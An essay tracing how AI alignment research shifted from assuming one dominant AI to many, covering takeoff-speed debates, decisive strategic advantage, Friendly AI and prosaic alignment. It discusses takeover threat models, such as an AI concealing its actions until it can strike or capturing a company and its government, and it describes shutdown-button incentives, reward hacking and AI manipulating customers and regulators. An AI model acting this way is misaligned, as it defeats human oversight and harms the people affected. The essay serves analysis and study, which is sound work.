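# From one dominant AI to many: how alignment research changed its assumed number of powerful systems, 2016 to 2025

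## The original argument for one dominant AI system

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field by Burden and colleagues (2023), calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Researchers took up the problem around the turn of the millennium because they expected machines far more capable than people, and they mostly pictured a single such machine. From about 2016 a growing number pictured many instead, including rival systems from rival companies, thousands of copies of the same model, and even whole economies run by AI. Designers have to get a system's goals right even if only one will end up in charge, but if many will share the world, somebody also has to work out how those systems deal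 with one another and whether people keep any influence among them.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take complete control of the world. An outcome is unipolar if one actor holds most of the power after advanced AI arrives, and multipolar if several independent actors do.

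A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gave a superintelligent machine as only one example, alongside a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another. The agency only has to be able to block any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. Any number of people or machines within a singleton can still pursue their own ends.

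Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton, one power at the top, would eventually form, and AI was only part of the reason. He also pointed to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms to nation states, and to problems such as arms races that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve. He recognised that a singleton that goes bad, unlike a state, has no neighbours to outcompete it or take in its emigrants. The expectation of a singleton therefore did not begin with the argument about self-improving software, which added a mechanism by which one could form suddenly.

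### How improvement would feed on itself

The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every such task would also design better machines. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, built a research programme on this idea. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012. In his default scenario, the first self-modifying AI to pass human level would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world" (quoted by Burden and colleagues).

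The fullest version of the argument came from Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, which appeared in 2014. He wrote the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how difficult that work is, so when it is high, a lot of effort produces a small gain. The effort comes from the project's own staff, the rest of the world (chip makers, academic researchers) and the AI itself. Early on, the AI contributes almost nothing. Bostrom's term "crossover" refers to the point at which the AI contributes more than the other two sources combined. After that, each gain in intelligence also adds to the effort that produces the next gain.

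Recalcitrance could be low at that stage for several reasons. A project with a working program can buy more computers and run more copies. A system that had just learned to read as well as a ten-year-old, but at machine speed, could read the Library of Congress in weeks. AI might stay below human level for years because one insight was missing, then go straight past that level once somebody found it. The range of human intelligence may also be narrower than it looks. In a 2008 chapter on AI as a global risk, Yudkowsky had argued that people put the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of minds, although the two are almost side by side on a wider scale. An AI could spend years below both and then cross the gap between them in about a month.

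Bostrom drew two curves to show what the ratio can produce. In the first, recalcitrance is constant and the AI puts all its intelligence into improving itself, so growth is exponential. The second starts from a system that doubles in capability every 18 months through outside effort alone, roughly the historical pace of computing. If that effort is steady, the doubling implies that recalcitrance falls as the system gets smarter. Once the AI adds its own effort, from crossover onward, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold gain takes 17.9 months in all. These figures are not reliable, because intelligence has no agreed unit and, as MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out, Bostrom offered the equations as a toy model, "intended for illustration only".

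### When a small lead grows

An intelligence explosion does not by itself produce a single winner. Suppose two projects follow the same growth curve three months apart, and neither learns from the other. If capability grows exponentially, doubling every 18 months, the leader stays about 12 percent ahead however capable both become. On Bostrom's faster curve, the leader is also about 12 percent ahead when it reaches crossover. But by the time it has improved a thousandfold from there, the follower has reached only about eight times the crossover level, so the leader is more than a hundred times as capable.

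A small lead widens in relative terms only if the system's percentage growth rate rises as it gets smarter, which means O/R must grow faster than I. Once the AI does nearly all the work on itself, O is roughly proportional to I, so recalcitrance (R) must keep falling. If R is constant, both projects grow exponentially and the ratio between them stays the same.

The leader also has to finish before the others can copy it. Bostrom compared the likely length of a takeoff with the gaps in earlier technology races. For six Cold War technologies, from the fission bomb to the missile with several independently aimed warheads, the second power trailed the first by about 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. A fast takeoff, which for him meant minutes to days, is shorter than all of those gaps, so the first project would finish before the next had started. In a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries,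 several projects would be under way at the same time. (Later writers instead define slow takeoff by how quickly the economy doubles.) A moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, could produce either outcome.

His example for the moderate case shows how much depends on the shape of the curve. Two projects are six months apart, and each needs a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence. If reaching crossover takes nine of those twelve months and everything after it takes three, the leader finishes three months before its rival reaches crossover. The leader can therefore pull away even though the two projects overlap for half the year.

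Tom Adamczewski, in an analysis of how the arguments about AI risk have changed, held that the book's case for a single winner relies on a discontinuous jump in capability. This is nearly right, but the six-month example contains only a very steep final stretch, not a jump. The case does require that steepness, and the reason to expect it is the strength of the feedback after crossover, which is disputed. A commenter on Adamczewski's analysis added that a decisive advantage depends on the gap between the best AI and the second best. The gap between AI and people can be enormous without producing a single winner.

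Followers usually benefit from copying the leader, but Bostrom thought that during the race a follower could fall too far behind to use what it saw. He also thought an AI project would leak less than a human one, since a program's modules have no private ambitions and rivals can't hire them away. This part of the argument seems weaker to me, or at least it also supports the opposite conclusion, because a thief who copies a finished program gets all of it at once. Bostrom conceded a version of this point when he discussed later breakthroughs, saying that the leader's advantage disappears if espionage speeds up as much as research does.

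### From a lead to control

A group with a decisive advantage may not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use the bomb to conquer anyone. In 1946 it proposed international control of nuclear technology under the Baruch plan, and Stalin refused. Bostrom listed what holds people back in such a position: they are averse to large gambles, they are unsure what will follow, the cost in lives is appalling, and conspirators have to worry about one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power, thirty-five of the sixty may then turn on the other twenty-five.

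Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI might have none of these restraints. A single unified agent has no fellow conspirators to coordinate with. It may also value resources without diminishing returns, which would make a risky bid for everything look worthwhile. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so a more intelligent system won't necessarily have kinder goals. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued that almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, because it can do little towards the goal otherwise. If these claims hold and one system gains a decisive advantage, what happens afterwards depends almost entirely on that system's values.

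The last step therefore depends on every earlier one. The AI must become easier to improve once it drives most of its own improvement, the takeoff must be shorter than the time rivals need to catch up, and the AI or its owner must be inclined to use the lead. A critic can accept that AI will become vastly superhuman and still reject the claim that one goal system will determine the future.

### The research that followed: Friendly AI

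If one AI system can impose its goals on everyone within days, its designers have only one attempt to get those goals right, because they can't release a flawed version and patch it after complaints. The case for Friendly AI, the early research programme to build a self-improving AI whose goals are safely good for humanity, follows almost directly from this reasoning.

In Yudkowsky's first framework, from 2001, the AI's main goal was to become more Friendly. It would refine its idea of Friendliness from experience by Bayesian updating, which means revising its beliefs according to the standard rule of probability. He later described most of his work from before 2002 as obsolete. His 2004 proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, addressed whose values the AI should follow. He chose humanity's, though not as people now express them. The AI should work out "our wish if we knew more, thought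 faster" and had grown up farther together, and act on that wish where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Burden and colleagues treat the proposal as a design philosophy rather than a blueprint, and they note an obvious gap in it, which is that it doesn't specify how much agreement is enough.

The assumption of a single dominant AI also shaped work on narrower problems. Nate Soares and colleagues, for example, asked how to give an AI a shutdown button that it will neither resist nor try to get pressed. If the system assigns too little value to being off, it has reason to stop people reaching the button, and if it assigns too much, it has reason to provoke them into pressing it. If the designers make it exactly indifferent, it has reason to gamble, because it can force a shutdown whenever the gamble fails. The problem involves only one AI and its overseers, and the work lies in designing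 that AI's preferences.

That was a sensible way to spend effort if the forecast was right. But it left out a good deal, including how two AI systems might bargain, whether one could check another's promises, and how competition between their owners would affect safety. Under the forecast, a world with several powerful systems would hardly exist long enough for these questions to matter.

### Dissent from the start

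Robin Hanson, an economist, disputed the forecast in a long exchange with Yudkowsky in 2008, known as the Foom debate after a nickname for a very fast takeoff. They also debated it live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, described the central disagreement in *Superintelligence 6*, a post of October 2014, as whether heavy effort on an AI before crossover would be enough for explosive growth, or else whether crossover is close to human level. Hanson doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. He also asked why the argument did not apply to every tool that helps people make tools. Douglas Engelbart had proposed a self-improving set of computer tools decades earlier. Computers did later speed up the design of computers, but this did not lead any single project to overtake the world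 economy.

Grace gave a worked example of why crossover may be far away. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its own staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05 percent of its work time, so its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast, which is very weak feedback. The feedback loop can dominate only if a project produces most of its own inputs, and real firms buy nearly all of theirs.

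In a comment under her next post, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Grace argued that most of a project's improvement before crossover comes from outside the project. This suggests that the outside world is improving at a similar pace, so the leader in that phase would have other projects close behind.

Readers also challenged the claim that large easy gains would still be available at human level. One asked why a machine that reads at enormous speed would reach human level without already having read most of the internet. The way language models have since been built supports this objection. Developers train them on huge bodies of text from the outset, and the models get better partly because of it.

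Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised the question of scale in a comment on the same post. One estimate in the discussion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Christiano pointed out that even a 10,000-fold rise would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Other participants replied that a project would not need to outproduce the world if it could steal from it or disrupt a few armies. That is a fair objection, though Christiano thought it more likely that states would seize the assets of a firm that had grown too strong.

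Hanson and Christiano disputed the forecast of one dominant system. Omohundro, whose work on self-preserving machines did much to support that forecast, disagreed about the remedy. In an October 2007 talk at Stanford, which Yudkowsky attended and a participant transcribed under Grace's post, Omohundro said the solution that made most sense to him was a large ecology of intelligent agents and humans under a common constitution. He said people might be too slow to monitor AI systems, but the systems could monitor each other. He admitted that the thinking had barely begun, and asked economists, psychologists and sociologists for help.

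Bostrom himself did not treat one winner as certain either. Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* covers multipolar scenarios, and much of it examines an economy of cheap, copyable digital workers, a kind of model he credited mainly to Hanson. In that economy, wages fall below what a human needs to live on, and almost all income goes to the owners of capital, whose long-run share has been about 30 percent. Bostrom compared human workers to American horses, whose numbers fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s as machines replaced them, though people, unlike horses, can own capital and vote. He said that analyzing such a world requires different methods from analyzing a singleton, including game theory, economics and evolutionary theory, because the outcome depends on how agents interact as well as on what each one values.

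But he was not confident that a world with many powerful systems would last, and the book describes several ways it could still end with a single power. A later breakthrough could give one power the decisive lead that none had gained in the first transition, and with research running at machine speed, a head start of a few days might be enough. Powers might also merge by treaty. Or a group of digital workers who all share one goal could outgrow rivals whose members look after themselves, since it would need fewer resources to keep its members cooperating.

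### What to count, and where to look

That last case shows why it is not much use to ask whether a piece of research assumes "one AI" or "many". A billion digital workers with a common goal are many by one count and one by another. There are at least four things a writer may be counting:

- trained models, meaning distinct products of a training process;
- running copies, of which a single model can have millions;
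- developers, the companies or states that build and control the systems;
- independent sets of goals, which is the count that decides whether an outcome is unipolar.

The assumed number of powerful systems can also play different roles in an argument. It can be part of the author's forecast, the technical problem the researcher works on day to day, or the success condition, which is the state of affairs that would count as having solved the problem.

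Friendly AI assumes a single independent set of goals in its forecast, its technical problem and its success condition. In the forecast, one self-improving system outpaces the rest, after which the other developers no longer matter. The forecast leaves open how many copies of that system run, and Bostrom thought there might be enough hardware for vast numbers of them. In the technical problem, the designers specify one goal system before it runs. In the success condition, that goal system governs the outcome for everybody, although under Coherent Extrapolated Volition it draws on the wishes of all humanity and could leave people free to live in very different ways. The number assumed can differ among the three parts, since a researcher can expect a dozen rival developers and still work only on the goals of one model.

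## Whether gradual progress means many near-equal systems

The forecast behind Friendly AI assumes a final stretch of progress too fast for rivals to catch up. Paul Christiano disputed this assumption in *Takeoff speeds*, a February 2018 essay. He accepted that AI would become far more capable than people, and he thought the whole change might take only a few years. But he expected slightly weaker systems to arrive first and transform the economy, and he expected the leader's competitors to own some of them.

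Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) observed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that people who thought a single winner unrealistic often cited Christiano in support. But Christiano's essay is mainly about how fast AI changes the world, and a claim about speed doesn't settle how many developers end up with comparable systems without further premises.

### What Christiano meant by slow

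Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output, the total value of what the world economy produces, doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The four-year period must end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise, any one-year doubling would satisfy the condition, because it would fall within a four-year period over which output at least doubles.

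In his September 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano put current growth at 3 to 4 percent a year, which doubles output in roughly twenty years. He expected several years of growth at about 19 percent, roughly five times the current rate and enough to double output in four years, before anything faster, such as the 100 percent growth that doubles output in one year. He rejected a fast scenario in which growth goes "from 3%/year to 3000%/year without stopping at 30%/year".

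*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that "slow" is a poor name for gradual progress because people predictably take it to mean that powerful AI is far off, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. A later model by Tom Davidson shows how quick a smooth takeoff can be. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Davidson expected about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. Alexander compared this to Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is still dangerously steep.

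AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, reached a similar view from the history of technology in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). It counts an advance as a discontinuity if it pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would predict, and it gives the size in years. If the best program normally gains 20 points a year on a test and a new one gains 100 at once, that is a five-year discontinuity. Large discontinuities are very rare across all technologies. AI Impacts found no convincing argument that AI would be an exception, though it called the question open.

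Christiano's definition and the AI Impacts measure both compare the state of the art with its own past. Neither measures the gap between the best developer and the second best, on which a decisive advantage depends. Progress could be smooth even if one company were far ahead of the rest, and five companies could all make the same sudden jump in the same month.

### Why the leader should have company

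Christiano's case for close rivals is mostly economic. He argued that if a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth somebody's while to raise half as much and train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", because they would have earned six months of absurd profits. Similarly, if the final system would give its owner a decisive advantage, a rival could have spent less, sooner, to gain a large military advantage and used it to seize the owner's assets.

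He applied this to self-improvement too. If one system can go from human level to overwhelming power in a day, then years earlier another system could have done it in a month, and would have done so first. He expected AI to overtake human researchers at about the point where it improves as fast as they do. At that point its usefulness might take around a year to double, much longer than the weeks or days of a fast takeoff.

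The last step, as the wiki page *Soft-hard takeoff* reconstructs it, is that even if somebody reaches takeoff first, the runners-up have AI that is almost as capable, so they can fight back fairly effectively. All of these systems would be near-peers, meaning they are close enough in capability that none can simply override the others.

"Slightly worse" in Christiano's argument could mean slightly earlier or slightly less capable. As progress speeds up, the same gap in time becomes a larger gap in capability.

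### What a six-month lead is worth

The earlier example of two projects on the same exponential curve, three months apart, has a general form. If the follower trails by a time L and capability doubles every d, the leader has completed L/d more doublings. Without copying, its best system is therefore ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d)

For a lead of six months, this gives:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage from a six-month lead | Lead needed for a tenfold advantage |
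|---|---|---|
| four years | 1.09 times | 13.3 years |
| one year | 1.41 times | 3.3 years |
| one month | 64 times | 3.3 months |

All of these curves are perfectly smooth. With a four-year doubling, the two developers are near-peers by almost any standard, and with a one-month doubling they clearly aren't. (The four-year and one-year rows borrow Christiano's thresholds, which measure output. Capability could double faster or slower than that, and it has no agreed unit, so the factors are useful only for comparing cases.)

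Christiano himself expected progress to speed up, and in the 2021 debate he described doubling times falling continuously from twelve months to six to three. If capability followed that pattern and the leader stayed six months ahead, its advantage would be a factor of 1.4 at the end of the twelve-month doubling, 2 at the end of the six-month one and about 2.8 at the end of the three-month one. A further doubling in six weeks would raise it to about 4.8. Companies that started out nearly level would then be far apart without any sudden jump in capability.

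Copying, by contrast, reduces the leader's advantage. L is the time until the follower can do what the leader does by any means, including theft. A developer may be eighteen months ahead in research, but if its methods leak after three months, L is three months. With a doubling time of one year, the leak reduces the developer's advantage from 2.8 times to about 1.2 times.

Gradual progress is compatible with one dominant developer or with a dozen similar ones. The outcome depends on how much time separates the leader from its rivals, how fast capability is doubling at the time, how quickly methods spread, and how large an advantage anyone would need to take control.

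### Hoarded ideas and public ones

Kokotajlo made the best-known argument that a gradual takeoff could still produce a single winner. He granted Christiano's slogan that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI would gain the ability to take over the world, though he thought a project with a well-behaved AI might choose not to use it.

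Kokotajlo drew his evidence from military history. On the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate skill, a player 400 points ahead of another wins about 90 percent of the time. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany in 1939 stood some 400 points above the entire world of about 1910. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He inferred that since industrialisation a 30-year lead over everybody else would have been enough to conquer the world, although no country gained one. If history ran 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead would fall to between three years and about four months.

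Technology companies sometimes have leads of that length. To show how one could last, Kokotajlo described projects that each publish some discoveries and keep others private. Every project can use the public discoveries, but only the leader can use the leader's private ones, so the leader keeps progressing slightly faster than any single rival. It can stay ahead without out-inventing the rest of the world combined, which his critics had said a winner would need to do.

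He also doubted that leaks would speed up as much as research, because spies and their employers would still be human. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project does. The leader could also afford to keep its work secret, as DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept funding it.

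In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies stop publishing, but spying, leaks and sales cut the front-runner's lead from one year to six months. He thought this could still be enough, because six months would by then equal 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That range looks too high. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, six months equals 5 to 50 years, and it reaches his own 30-year threshold only if the speed-up is at least sixtyfold.

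Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake himself a few months later and described it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage). He had treated a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time. If the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 a year, the rival is three years behind. If public research then makes everyone ten times as fast, the rival gains 100 ideas a year and acquires those 30 in under four months.

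He compared competing projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway. If one enters the ramp three seconds ahead, it will still be three seconds ahead on the highway, although the distance between them will have grown. This represents the case where every project keeps all its advances to itself. Public research is like a strong wind behind both cars. If the wind provides 90 percent of the acceleration, the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

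In the lead formula, if each developer makes its own progress, L stays fixed while d falls, and the leader's advantage grows. If nearly all progress is public, L falls about as fast as d, and the advantage hardly changes. In that case, a company three years ahead before a tenfold speed-up ends up about four months ahead, whereas Kokotajlo's calculation requires a three-year lead. The number of near-equal developers therefore depends more on who does the research and who can read it than on whether progress is smooth.

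One reader of the review thought the original claim survived with adjusted time margins. Kokotajlo said the corrected version of his argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion", since a widely distributed takeoff tends to erase leads automatically. But he thought a single corporation would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He gave no derivation for the 30 percent, so it is best read as a guess.

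Another reader pointed out that spying and leaking are social activities, which may not speed up just because technology does. If they don't, hoarding gets easier as research accelerates. Kokotajlo agreed that this made a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier accelerations, but was unsure whether it could outweigh the effect of public progress.

### How much advantage control takes

Christiano disagreed less than Kokotajlo had assumed. He agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do it.

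Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company capturing the US government from within rather than fighting it. It would use better technology for lobbying and activism, probably after AI systems had taken over the company. Small groups have often gained control of large ones. This is a fair point, and it weakens any attempt to infer the number of powers from a capability ratio, because an advantage of 1.4 might be enough to win an election but not a war. A commenter on the review suggested that an AI controlling more than half of world output could probably win by brute force, which would put an upper limit on the advantage needed. Nobody in the discussion offered a convincing lower limit.

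Kokotajlo noted that any great power of 1910 could have overrun most of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in the way. Rivals could likewise band together against a leading AI developer and shut it out of their shared technology. He answered that AI research depends heavily on a few gifted people talking face to face, so countries would find it harder to pool than trade. He added that a successful coalition is just another project, and could itself gain the decisive advantage. This is true if we count only the powers at the top, since a coalition can be a singleton. But a coalition of five developers may contain five sets of goals, and its members would have to keep bargaining with one another after they had won.

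### Smooth inputs and sudden results

Yudkowsky objected to an earlier step in the argument. In September 2021 he went through *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage and then debated Christiano. He was willing to grant that some precursor always exists, but he denied that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology has anything like 95 percent of the effect.

Yudkowsky thought AI self-improvement could have a threshold like that of a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each splitting atom sets off an average of 0.999 further splits but grows without limit at 1.001. He pointed to chimpanzees, which have most of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of the impact. Strategy can also produce thresholds. An AI would wait while it could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing, then strike once it could hide everything. If he is right, a runner-up with an almost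 identical system may be unable to counter the leader, and a lead of days could be decisive.

Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas developers aim directly for useful systems and so should get usefulness in small steps. Yudkowsky thought this dismissed the most informative case available in favor of an intuition about smoothness. Neither had a way to settle the disagreement. Christiano did accept one way that takeoff could be sudden: people might refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it can do, and then one day change their minds.

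They also disagreed about whether output is a useful measure. Yudkowsky expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep AI from showing up much in the economic figures, so that growth would stay near 5 percent until everyone died. He said that designing a vaccine already takes about a day and approval takes the rest of the time. Under very strict regulation, a world might never see a four-year doubling of output, even with a dozen evenly matched AI developers. By the definition, it would then count as a fast takeoff if anything dramatic followed.

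### Crowded fields

Much of Christiano's confidence came from his claim that investment makes progress more gradual. One clever team can leap ahead when few people work on a problem, but when many do, they have already made the easy gains and progress comes in small steps. He attributed the jump in computer Go to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had held the records. He expected trillions of dollars to be invested in AI by the time it could transform the world.

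Yudkowsky thought this view assumed that everybody already knows which path leads to powerful AI. He said somebody could spend a billion dollars on the crucial method before anyone else had spent a hundred million, just as very little of the enormous spending on transport in the Wright brothers' day went on aeroplanes.

When Christiano and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion in November 2021, Yudkowsky asked whether the argument depended on world-changing AI coming from the mainstream of the field. Christiano said that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". They tested their views on EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. By one estimate, a version of DeepMind's earlier program MuZero would have needed about four times as many frames to play as well. Yudkowsky considered this a large jump at the research frontier, but Christiano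 thought the benchmark was neglected and that earlier methods had probably improved on it by factors of four and two in the preceding years. He said he would be seriously surprised by a big commercial application from a clever insight in an uncrowded area, and predicted that anything close to transformative AI would have far more work behind it than language models had in 2021.

How crowded a field looks depends largely on how broadly it is defined. In 1903, powered flight had few competitors, but transport as a whole had many. Christiano's prediction is most definite when he states it as an amount of money, because nobody can redefine the field afterwards.

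But even a crowded field can have a persistent leader. Yudkowsky mentioned the chipmaker TSMC, and asked how Nvidia kept a lead that Christiano estimated let it charge ten times what its chips would otherwise sell for. Christiano guessed that the lead wouldn't last. He had favoured other semiconductor companies over Nvidia during the previous year, but his semiconductor shares rose 50 percent while Nvidia rose 70. Nvidia's growth since then has not supported his guess. Heavy investment seems more likely to produce steady progress than to produce equal competitors.

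Yudkowsky conceded that powerful AI might come from many firms competing for profit and adding small improvements. He thought everybody would still die, because none of the firms would know how to control what they had built.

### The odds they gave

Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander's summary of the dispute. In a comment on the debate, Christiano put 10 to 20 percent on the more extreme version that Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky gave no percentage for takeoff itself, but he called it "massively overdetermined" that no four-year doubling would come first.

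Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, because Yudkowsky's view allowed fairly ordinary progress until shortly before the end. They settled on whether an AI built before the contest would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he put the probability below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. Since Yudkowsky's figure was about twice Christiano's, a gold would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, enough to double his weight relative to Christiano's in an average of their forecasts.

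Christiano wrote in advance that an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. He also warned that the result would be weak evidence about progress in crowded fields, because theorem proving had attracted little investment.

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad under the contestants' rules, with two exam sessions of four and a half hours and no internet (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation. The result favoured Yudkowsky on the bet, but OpenAI was not the lone front-runner he had forecast, because Google had a gold-level result within days.

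## Prosaic alignment: many systems in the forecast, one in the technical problem

Christiano expected several developers to have similarly powerful AI, but the research problem he chose concerns a single system. He described this problem, which he called prosaic AI alignment, in November 2016, more than a year before *Takeoff speeds*. "Prosaic" AI would match human abilities without any new discovery about how intelligence works. Developers would build it with roughly the methods they already have, above all reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward.

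He gave this possibility more than a 10 percent chance. Over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that require an understanding of how to think. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work would be worth perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI came within 15 years, and AI that came that soon was more likely to be prosaic.

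### Starting from existing methods

Friendly AI started from the goals that designers should specify, whereas Christiano took the training process as given. Somebody could already write a program that might become superhuman with enough computing power and tuning, so researchers could ask what they would do if it worked. In 2016 they had no good answer. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can calculate, and nobody knew how to turn what people want into one. (A program that training has selected for high reward need not be aiming at reward, as Christiano later agreed, but this doesn't tell anybody how to make it aim at what they want.)

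Christiano argued against waiting until the details of the real system were clear, because he thought the existing alignment proposals hardly depended on them. Even if every possible design needed a completely different solution, knowing the design in advance would speed up the work by at most a factor of 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design. If p is one in four, a researcher who bets on that design now has a three in four chance of wasting the effort. Waiting therefore makes the research at most four times as efficient, but it uses up the years before the system arrives.

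Christiano's example of what could go wrong already involved many systems. He imagined a reinforcement-learning system running a company for profit. The company makes cheaper products than its human competitors, but it also manipulates people and influences government policy. The shareholders gain as long as they control the system's hardware and reward and the law can restrain the company. Christiano expected such companies to outgrow both kinds of control, and he was pessimistic about a world they dominated. But the fault in his example lies in how each system was trained.

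Some researchers at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible, and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that it is very hard to prove a problem has no solution, because the proof has to rule out every method anyone might try. He added that a convincing proof would be useful, because developers would then know that they had to coordinate and could not count on catching up later. The two camps were closer than this exchange suggests, since MIRI's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* presented the institute's own new project on advanced AI that resembles present-day machine learning.

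### A robot and its owner

Earlier that year, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had given machine-learning researchers five problems that they could start experimenting on at once. Christiano was one of the six authors. They set aside scenarios about superintelligence, which they thought encouraged imprecise speculation, and used a robot that cleans an office:

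- It may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (side effects).
- It may switch off its own vision if its reward depends on seeing no mess (reward hacking).
- Its owner can't check every decision about what is rubbish and what is somebody's phone (scalable oversight).
- It may put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop (safe exploration).
- Its office habits may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

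Each of these problems has a single learner. Other agents appear in the paper as part of the robot's surroundings or as components of its design. For instance, a crude way to prevent side effects is to penalise the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start. Amodei and colleagues point out that such a robot would also resist changes that anyone else made. They add that the real aim is to avoid harming other agents' interests, though the method they cite for this has one AI and one human. They also suggest making the reward function a separate agent that looks for cases where the robot claims success and a person would disagree. The two trained components would then have opposed jobs within one machine that has one owner.

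"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes closest to Christiano's later work in its discussion of oversight. The best reward for a cleaning robot would be the owner's opinion after a few hours of inspection, but nobody has time to do that after every attempt. So the robot receives the true score only occasionally, on a random 10 percent of attempts in one suggested experiment, and has to learn quicker ways to predict it. It may find that asking "is the room clean?" works almost as well as a full inspection, and that checking for visible dirt is quicker still. Hiding the mess under a rug would please the owner briefly, but the owner's first reaction would then no longer predict the result of an inspection, so a robot judged by the inspection has reason not to do it.

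Amodei and colleagues did not forecast how many powerful systems there would be. They wanted problems small enough to test in 2016, which is sufficient to explain why they studied one robot. Their choice is therefore not evidence that they expected one AI to dominate.

### Failure without a single winner

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described two ways to lose control of AI, both in a world that has deployed it fairly broadly. He rejected the usual picture of catastrophe, in which one malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

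The first begins with measurement. Trial and error can show which messages will persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether her victory would bring about the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes people much better at pursuing whatever they can measure quickly, so companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. For a while people notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually choosing measures also becomes so complicated that people hand it to AI systems, which pursue measurable targets of their own.

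A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Meanwhile, people may be getting richer, so there may never be a moment when everybody agrees that something has gone wrong. Christiano compared humans to Americans, who are better off in absolute terms as China grows, unless there is a conflict. He worried about humanity's share of influence over the future, which can shrink even while humanity gets richer.

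This story requires many running systems (Christiano wrote of "millions of optimizers"), but not many developers or even many trained models. If one company supplied the same model to every bank and police force, each customer would still give it a different measurable target. The story also doesn't require any system to seek power or get ahead of the rest.

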